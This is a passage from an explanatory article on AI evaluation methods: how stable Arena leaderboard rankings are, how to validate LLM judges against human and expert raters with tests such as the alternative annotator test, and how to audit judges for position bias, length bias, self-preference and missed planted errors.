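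Upsets like these have a large influence because a vote's pull on a rating is proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, the gap is 0.05 for a win and 0.95 for a loss, so a loss pulls the rating down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up.

Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so their result doesn't mean that losing two random votes would matter. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that 30 random changes barely affected the overall order, but they could change the leader in the same Arena dataset by removing five chosen votes or reversing three. Making a lower-ranked model overtake its neighbour so clearly that their intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes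 on average. Removing an influential model could also reorder much of a leaderboard, which is another reason to track retirements.

On MT-Bench, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to change the leader. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions made the ranking more stable. But MT-Bench compared only six models of very different strength, so the larger gaps between them may explain at least part of the stability. Rankings can also be fragile without careless voting, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

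People can also manipulate votes. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a small share of manipulated votes changed the top ranks. Arena's filters reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

### What a lead means

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a lead into an expected score, with ties counting as half a win. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin of error for the lead is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Gemini 4 Carbon in mid-November 2026, this gives:

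| Opponent's rank | Carbon's lead | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 ± 11 points | 50.6% |
| 3 | 15 ± 12 points | 52.2% |
| 10 | 29 ± 11 points | 54.2% |
| 100 | 87 ± 11 points | 62.3% |

A lead of 4 points doesn't show which model voters prefer. Judging from Arena's leaderboard without ties, about a quarter of the votes involving the top two models have no winner, so even if the lead were exact, Carbon would win only about 381 of 1,000 direct contests and lose about 369. Establishing such a small lead would take roughly 100,000 votes for each model.

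The 15-point lead over third place is larger than its margin of error, even though the two models' rank spreads overlap, so Arena's rule of treating overlapping spreads as ties is cautious. But for a newly released model, private testing could account for several points of such a lead, which is a reason to wait until the "preliminary" label is removed. The 29-point lead over tenth place is unlikely to be noise, but the tenth-placed model would still score about 46% against the leader.

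A lead on the whole leaderboard may also shrink or vanish on a particular kind of task. On software and IT prompts, Carbon led Argon by only one point on 22 November. Smaller categories have wider margins of error, and in one, Arena gives the leader a margin of error of 19 points and a rank spread of 1 to 13. A lead does not show that either model is good enough, because voters can reject both answers more often without changing the gap between the two ratings.

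Price can matter more than a modest rating gap. Arena lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 1,481, 46 points behind Carbon, and describes it as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. The formula gives it an expected score of 43% against Carbon, which may be good enough for someone with thousands of routine questions to answer.

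## Comparing an LLM judge with human raters

Few evaluators can collect votes on Arena's scale, so many use an LLM judge instead. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. To validate a judge, the evaluator has people and the judge rate the same items, then checks whether the judge agrees with people about as well as another person would.

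### Preparing the comparison

The evaluator first fixes the rubric, the scale, the judge's prompt and the exact model version, since changing any of these can change the verdicts. Human raters and the judge need the same information. If only the judge sees a reference answer, they are doing different tasks.

The items should be a random sample of what the judge will grade later, with the same mix of systems, topics and difficulty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison. That is a bare minimum, because if a judge matches people on 80% of 30 items, the margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 8 points for 100 items.

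A random sample may contain too few of the failures that matter most. If 5% of answers are unsafe, 100 random items will include about five unsafe ones. The evaluator can add items that the judge rejected, but must then weight the results by how often the judge accepts and rejects answers. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of answers, and people check 50 that it accepted and 50 that it rejected. If they confirm 90% of the acceptances and 60% of the rejections, raw agreement in the sample is 75%. Agreement on the judge's normal workload is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

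At least three people should rate each item before seeing the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, people first labelled independently, and Cohen's kappa between their majority label and the judge's was 0.31. They then returned only to the items where they had disagreed with the judge, read its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Kappa rose to 0.91. This second round could hardly have lowered agreement, because nobody reconsidered the items where they already agreed with the judge. The 0.31 is the better estimate, and it was close to the agreement among the people themselves (Fleiss' kappa = 0.35).

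Finally, the evaluator tunes the judge on different items from those used to test it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, took the examples for their prompts from 99 of their 600 sentiment sentences and tested the judges on the other 501. Trying many prompts on the test items and keeping the best score inflates the result in the same way as testing many versions of a model on Arena. If 20 prompts each matched people 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the best score on 100 items would average about 83%.

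### A fair human baseline

Many studies compare the LLM judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several human ratings, but compare human raters only with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that this favours the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise from the label. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, their expected correlation is 0.50 with another person's ratings but 0.61 with the average of three other people's. A judge as good as a typical person would therefore seem to beat people by 0.11. Looking separately at items where people disagreed makes this problem worse, because selecting those items necessarily lowers human agreement.

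An evaluator can compare the judge with human raters fairly by scoring each person against the pooled label of the other people, and scoring the judge against that same label. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat the judge as one more rater and calculate agreement for every pair of raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses a matched baseline and finds that people still outperform LLM judges overall on three benchmarks.

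Han and colleagues use a different rule for answers that have a reference answer. They call a judge human-like if its average kappa with the human raters is within one standard deviation of the raters' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. A judge that agreed with the raters much more than they agreed with one another would fail, which makes sense when the goal is to imitate people but not when it is to find the best judge.

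### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons establishes how large a shortfall is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three annotators and, in their experience, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches that of the annotator left out.
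2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Draws count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's rate, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the reduced human rate. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
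5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical scores, the first step uses the distance between scores in place of matches.

Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Cara, and an LLM judge each label 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe". With only two labels, the judge does better than Ana when Ben and Cara both agree with the judge but not with her. It does worse than Ana only when all three experts agree and the judge disagrees with them, which happens on 18 answers. The judge and Ana tie on every other answer.

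| | Ana left out | Ben left out | Cara left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge does better | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Annotator does better | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Draw | 68 | 74 | 78 |
| Judge at least as good | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Annotator at least as good | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Annotator's lead | 4 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| p-value with ε = 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.093 |

For Ben, the average difference is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.50, so the test statistic is:

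t = (0.10 − 0.20) / (0.50 / √100) = −2.0

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the judge would pass by beating Ana and Ben. But each test adds another chance of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins. With three annotators, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the middle one with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. Only the win against Ana remains significant, so the judge's winning rate is one third and it fails.

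The result depends heavily on the sample size. With 200 items and the same percentages, the judge would also beat Ben and so pass, despite being no better. A judge can therefore fail because it is poor or because the sample was too small.

The allowance matters just as much, because all three experts did better than this judge and it could not have won against any of them without one. Calderon and colleagues make the allowance largest for experts because experts cost the most to hire. But mistakes often do the most harm in tasks that need experts. Someone grading medical advice could reasonably choose a smaller allowance than someone sorting restaurant reviews, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

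Calderon and colleagues rank judges by what they call the average advantage probability, which is the average of the "judge at least as good" row. It is 82% in this example, but most of that comes from draws.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed when given plain instructions and no examples. Two of the models could not read images, so they were not tested on the two image datasets.

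| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Allowance | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
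| WAX | Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Comparisons of chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| *SummEval* | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

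The LLMs passed in 25 of 56 cases. They did best at identifying opinions in short texts and worst at judging the quality of AI outputs, which is what LLM judges are usually used for. No model passed on MT-Bench, even with other prompts, although Zheng and colleagues had used MT-Bench to argue for LLM judges. This may be partly because only about two people labelled each MT-Bench item, so leaving one out usually left a single person as the standard.

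An LLM judge can pass on a whole dataset but fail on part of it. All the models passed on the colour of skin lesions but did poorly on their shape. On *SummEval*, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

*SummEval* also exposed a weakness in the ranking measure. The small model Mistral had the highest average advantage probability, at 0.62, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. GPT-4o had a lower advantage probability of 0.48 but a higher correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven mix of scores. When most summaries deserve a similar score, a judge can stay close to the human scores by giving nearly every summary that score.

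### When raters share few items

The alternative annotator test requires people who have rated some of the same items. If 1,000 crowdworkers each rate five items, leaving one worker out gives only five comparisons, which is far too few for a t-test. Many datasets also omit the raters' identities, so the test can't leave out one rater at a time.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the judge against a typical rater from the pool. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with, for example, three human labels each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the second alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the second alpha is above the limit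 in at least 95% of the samples.

They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, including 11 that didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. The datasets covered text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 (47%) when each used the best of five prompting techniques. Selecting the best of five gives each judge several chances to pass, so a team that chooses its prompt this way should confirm the result on new items. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 as well.

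An evaluator can also choose the wrong judge if too few items have labels from both people and the judge. Suppose judge A matches human labels 80% of the time and judge B 72%, with independent errors. B will match more labels than A in about 19% of samples of 30 items, 8% of samples of 100 and 1% of samples of 300. Ratings on other items, even thousands of them, don't make this comparison more precise.

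Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement among people for the judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the pool, so an evaluator who cares about a particular group should test that group separately. The test is also limited because people supply two of the three labels in the mixed panel. If the evaluator then uses the judge alone, no human raters can outvote it when it repeats a mistake.

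### What prompts, scales and models change

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges, using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The judges scored sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and the researchers converted the scores to the 1-to-7 scale that human raters had used. On average, the judges' mean scores differed from the human means by only 0.11 points. The worst design was off by 0.76 points, and changing the scale alone could shift a judge's mean by up to 0.93 points.

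Prompt detail made little difference for sentiment, where human raters agreed closely (alpha = 0.86), but mattered more for toxicity, where they agreed less (alpha = 0.68). Adding examples and a description of each score reduced the average bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint.

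The evidence on the best rating scale is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors with scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 than with scales of seven whole numbers. Li and colleagues found that people and LLMs agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Both people and LLMs used every scale in that study, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters used only one. A finer scale may help a judge approximate the average of many people's ratings, which can fall between whole numbers, without helping individuals rate more consistently.

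Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked judges whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched a reference. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but much of that follows from how the researchers defined a correct verdict. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, the researchers treated their verdict as correct. This rule settled 553 of the 600 items, including 429 on which every design agreed and therefore scored 100%. If all the judges misread a reference in the same way, the researchers would count them as right.

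The prompt barely affected accuracy, but it did affect leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. An average judge made only about 21 errors, so a drop of 28.9 points means that only about six errors changed from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting a correct one. Six errors could still decide a close comparison between two systems if one of them produced most of the doubtful answers. Lowering the models' reasoning effort had no effect on accuracy or leniency.

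Asking a judge to reason step by step is common advice, but the results are uneven. Calderon and colleagues found that it made judges worse in 45% of cases, while adding four labelled examples helped nearly all of them. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of judges on AI agents' use of tools, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to agreement. Structured rubrics improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and system. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend step-by-step reasoning to make a judge's scores vary less when the prompt changes, but more consistent scores don't necessarily agree better with people's.

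More elaborate methods can also do worse than simple ones. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of having LLMs grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric worked best, reducing error relative to expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline autograders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did refining the prompt automatically. The refined prompts sometimes fitted the artificial examples used to develop them but failed on real answers.

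### Specialist work

In some cases, the single-rubric judges in the RAND report came at least as close to the expert scores as non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison with non-experts was a small pilot. It supports replacing non-experts with such a judge, but not replacing the experts who supplied the scores, so Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their judges against experts.

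In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 prompts in each field. The experts agreed with the LLM judge on 68% of overall preferences in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Judging these results requires knowing how often two experts in the same field agree with each other. If two dietitians agreed 70% of the time, the judge would agree with a dietitian almost as often as a colleague would, but if they agreed 90% of the time, it would do much worse than a colleague.

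OpenAI compared LLM judges with experts on two of its benchmarks. On HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical conversations, GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets criteria written by physicians. In five of seven themes, it agreed with physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. The medical grader may have done better because deciding whether an answer mentions a particular symptom is easier than choosing the better of two business plans.

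*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares judges with five experts who assessed scientific laws proposed by LLMs.

| What the judge assessed | Judge and the experts' pooled label | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model had memorised the law | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (weighted kappa) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

All three of the judge's kappas are within the experts' range, but this comparison favors the judge because the study scored it against a pooled label and the experts against one another. Even with that advantage, the judge's kappa for validity was only at the bottom of the range. In a fairer comparison from the same study, the judge's kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, not far from the range between experts.

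LLM judges matched human raters much less closely on legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three LLM judges scored analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than the people did (alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09), but each LLM judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human consensus. The study concludes that the LLM judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

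An alpha of 0.09 also means that the human scores were mostly noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, even an ideal judge's scores could correlate with the average of three raters at only about 0.48. The human raters and the judges still ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, so the judges may be good enough for choosing a setting, even though their scores for individual cases are unreliable.

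Judging research ideas is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked LLMs to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was clearly worse than people but barely distinguishable from chance. It was also the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely.

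Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score below 50% about half the time, so a slightly lower score doesn't show that the model tends to pick worse proposals. The newer models are much stronger at mathematics and programming than their predecessors, but that progress evidently did not make them better at predicting which proposals experts would favour.

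### What a match with experts proves

A judge that passes one of these tests can stand in for one more rater of the same kind on similar items. Choosing a different panel can change the result, as Narayanan found with the experts and crowdworkers on *SummEval*. Forcing raters to pick one label when several are defensible can also change it, as Guerdan and colleagues showed.

High agreement may also come from the easy items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines whether LLMs can replace people in finding faulty pairs in BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A panel of LLMs matched the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But only 5.5% of the pairs are faulty, so a validator that approved every pair would have been right 94.5% of the time. The LLM panel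 found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the five people found 44%.

LLM judges of meeting summaries made a similar mistake. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people checked 741 of a judge's decisions about individual facts. On completeness, the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with them less often on whether a summary was concise and faithful to the meeting. In 87% to 94% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted something that a person rejected. An evaluator who used this judge to count fabrications would therefore underestimate their number.

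People and judges can also struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models rate the *SummEval* summaries. They used a statistical model to account for each summary's quality, each rater's harshness and each criterion's difficulty, then measured how far the ratings strayed from its predictions. Estimates of summary quality from the larger judges and the three experts had a correlation of 0.69, but the remaining errors had a correlation of only 0.09. Some of that gap is unavoidable because errors estimated from three people are very noisy. The differences between criteria are more informative. Consistency with the article was hard for the LLMs in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the LLMs in 35% and for people in 57%. A team with little expert time could spend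 it on checking consistency and leave more of the coherence ratings to the judge.

A judge can agree perfectly with human raters and still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority label, or their average for numerical scores. If most dietitians believe an outdated claim, a judge that corrects it will score lower. On TASTE, a judge could match the experts' choices every time and still favour projects that would fail if carried out.

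When experts make mistakes, a judge's rate of agreement with them is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. Suppose experts are right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a judge agrees with them on 68%. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 48%, if it is wrong whenever the experts are, to 88%, if it is right whenever they are wrong. Collecting more labels from the same experts would make the 68% more precise without narrowing this range, but even a small set of questions with known answers would begin to narrow it.

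## Auditing an LLM judge for bias and against known answers

A judge that matches experts on most items may still change its verdict when someone swaps the order of the two answers or pads one of them. Comparisons with human raters rarely reveal this, because they usually include only one version of each item. An audit tests the judge on altered versions of the same item and on items with a known correct verdict.

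| Test | What the evaluator does | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Shows the same pair in both orders | Picks the same answer |
| Repetition | Sends an identical item again | Gives the same verdict |
| Length and style | Pads or reformats an answer without improving it | Ignores or penalises the padding |
| Related models | Compares judges from different companies | Doesn't favour its own company's systems |
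| Planted errors | Adds a known mistake to a good answer | Marks the answer down |
| Objective answers | Uses pairs in which only one answer is correct | Picks the correct answer |

Norman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest audit of this kind. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers. The judges compared answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench includes human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for correctness in areas such as maths and coding, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers suppressed or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so the same models might behave differently when they reason first.

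### Swapping the answers

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. Norman and colleagues measured it for 17 of the judges, and it averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The table shows six of those judges. Test-retest agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Test-retest agreement | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa (rank), MT-Bench | Kappa (rank), JudgeBench |
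|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) |

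A flip can come from position bias or from a judge answering partly at random. The direction of the flips helps separate the two. Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is how often the judge picks the answer in position A across both orders. MiniMax M2.7 flipped about as often as Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but its position bias was only 0.020, so its flips went in both directions. Qwen's position bias was 0.192, the highest of the 21.

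Taken literally, 0.192 means that Qwen picked the same position about 69% of the time, which doesn't fit its flip rate. If Qwen prefers the same answer after the swap, it has picked each position once, so only flips can move P(A) away from 50%. Qwen flipped on 18.9% of pairs, so P(A) could be at most 59.5%, a bias of 0.095. The published figure may be on a different scale, or ties may have affected it, since a judge that declares many ties picks A less than half the time even with no position preference. Qwen still changed many verdicts after a swap, but an evaluator who sets a limit on position bias should first check how the software calculates it.

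Position effects also depend heavily on the task. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose between the design of a published machine learning experiment and a copy with one planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one order right on about 46% of pairs (twice the difference between 66% and 43%), compared with flipping on only 2% to 4% of pairs in the other audit. The choices here were much closer, because the designs in each pair were nearly identical and the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first.

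Scoring each answer separately removes the order effect but can make a judge less accurate. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score single designs from 0 to 100, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it compared two designs. The two methods also agreed only weakly about which pairs a model got right. An audit of pairwise verdicts is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge will score single answers.

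### Repeating the same item

To measure test-retest agreement, the evaluator sends the judge the same items at least three times with response caching turned off, since a cache would return the first verdict again. Agreement also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

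An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest agreement on MT-Bench, but it picked the correct answer only 64.5% of the time on JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same problem with scores. Two small judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people. Those people agreed closely with one another (average pairwise correlation 0.967), so noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations. Llama-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average, and averaging more runs would not correct that.

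### Changing length and style

To test for length bias, the evaluator can pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says, then ask the judge to compare the original and padded versions in both orders. If the judge picks the padded version for 120 of 200 answers, the rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the rubric asks for concise answers, picking the padded version even half the time could be a fault.

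Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They conclude that length bias is much smaller than it was in 2023, though they limit this conclusion to their own prompt and measure.

This result should be treated with caution. A simple correlation doesn't adjust for quality, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers were slightly worse. The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction. Arena's voters also reward length, so a judge that imitates people should too. A mistake in combining the two orders could explain this. If the verdicts switched sides after each swap but the length differences did not, a real effect would cancel out.

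However, other recent evidence shows that stronger judges have less length bias but still have some, across successive sizes of Qwen3 and versions of MiniMax's models. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October guidance on auditing judges still lists a preference for longer, more confident answers among their common faults. An evaluator can easily test the judge they plan to use with padded answers instead of relying on either conclusion.

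Style can mislead judges in subtler ways than length. In *Tampered ML*, models sometimes treated detail, openness or standard practice as evidence of a sound experiment. One flawed design gave the method information it shouldn't have had. A judge noticed this leak but preferred the design anyway, because the leak was disclosed and the sound design was less specific. An evaluator can test for this by adding irrelevant detail or confident claims of rigour to wrong answers.

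### Does the judge favour related models?

A judge shows self-preference if it gives its own answers, or those of related models, higher scores than they deserve. High scores alone don't prove this, because the related model may really be better. Comparing judges from two companies helps, since a real advantage should appear under both. If A and B are systems from the two companies:

combined self-preference = A's lead over B from judge A − A's lead over B from judge B

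A difference in harshness cancels, because it affects both systems equally.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, made this comparison with spreadsheets built by AI agents. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 11.28 points under an OpenAI judge and by 11.58 points under an Anthropic judge. Combined self-preference was therefore −0.30, with an uncertainty of 0.65, so there was no sign that the judges favoured their own companies' systems. The Anthropic judge scored work 1.91 points lower on average, but this didn't affect the comparison.

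This result may not extend to judges without such a detailed rubric, because that rubric leaves little room for taste. The method also cannot detect a bias that both judges share equally. If both overrate A by the same amount, the overrating cancels out, just as A's real quality does.

An answer key can reveal that kind of bias. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers from its own model family and 15% of the wrong answers from another family. Quality probably doesn't explain the gap, because all these answers are wrong. The judge may favour its own family's style, or it may make the same errors as the related model and so accept its wrong answers. Either fault would unfairly raise the related model's position on a leaderboard.

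### Planting errors

The simplest way to test whether a judge detects mistakes is to add known mistakes to the work it grades. Poeltl and colleagues did this for the judge in MBABench-2.0, their benchmark for financial spreadsheets. The judge, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks up to 109 criteria, such as whether formulas refer to labelled assumptions instead of containing fixed numbers. For each criterion, they prepared one spreadsheet that clearly satisfied it and one that deliberately violated it, 218 in total. They ran the judge three times on each spreadsheet, then compared its verdicts on 12 real attempts with those of human experts.

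| | Planted examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Correct | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| False alarms, as a share of satisfied criteria | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all violations | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The judge missed real violations about three times as often as planted ones. The published rates imply that the 12 attempts contained about 220 violations and that the judge missed about 25 of them, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The planted violations were unambiguous by design, while agents' own mistakes can be partial or depend on context. Planted errors are therefore good for finding criteria that a judge can't apply, but they can make its overall miss rate look too low.

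Repeating the verdicts helped here, though it had not helped with Qwen 3 8B's position bias. Of the 654 individual verdicts, 12 were wrong, but the majority verdict across the three runs was wrong for only one of the 218 examples.

Small error rates also add up when a rubric is long. With 109 criteria and a false alarm rate of 1.8%, the judge would flag about two violations in a perfect spreadsheet. MBABench-2.0 therefore allows a few violations, which lets a perfect spreadsheet pass about 95% of the time. The judge also misses violations, so some bad spreadsheets pass too, and Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper limit.

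Some LLM judges miss errors much more often than they reject correct outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 LLMs judged AI-written feedback on 366 buggy school programs. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Overall agreement can hide this leniency when most outputs are correct, so evaluators should publish the two rates separately.

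### When the planted error is subtle

Finding a flaw in a research plan takes more judgment than finding a fixed number in a formula. *Tampered ML* contains 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each with one sound design and one with a planted flaw. The flaw typically changes only 2% of a design of about 1,050 words. For example, it might give one method more tuning than its rival, or use a metric that doesn't match the claim. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose the sound design in both presentation orders for about 78% of pairs. Random guessing would do so for 25%.

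Judges often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. Ebadian and colleagues examined the pairs that Opus 4.6 got right in only one order. They found that its reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. A second LLM assessed the reasoning, so the exact figure depends on that LLM's accuracy.

Telling the judge that one of the two designs had a flaw improved its accuracy on 896 hard pairs, and naming the type of flaw improved it further. Asking a judge to look for defects may therefore work better than asking which answer is better. But a judge told to look for defects may also report ones that don't exist, so evaluators should also test the new prompt on sound answers. An audit that tells the judge there is a flaw will overstate how well it does in normal use, where nobody knows whether there is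 one.

The evaluator also has to check that each planted error makes the answer worse. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs from *Tampered ML* and accompanying material. After adjusting for the large share of hard pairs in this sample, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. The reviewers confirmed the flaw in only 52 of the 79 reviewed pairs (66%) that three leading models had all failed. In many of the others, the edit was a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are therefore probably faults in the benchmark, and even a perfect judge might score well below 100%.

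### Testing on objective answers

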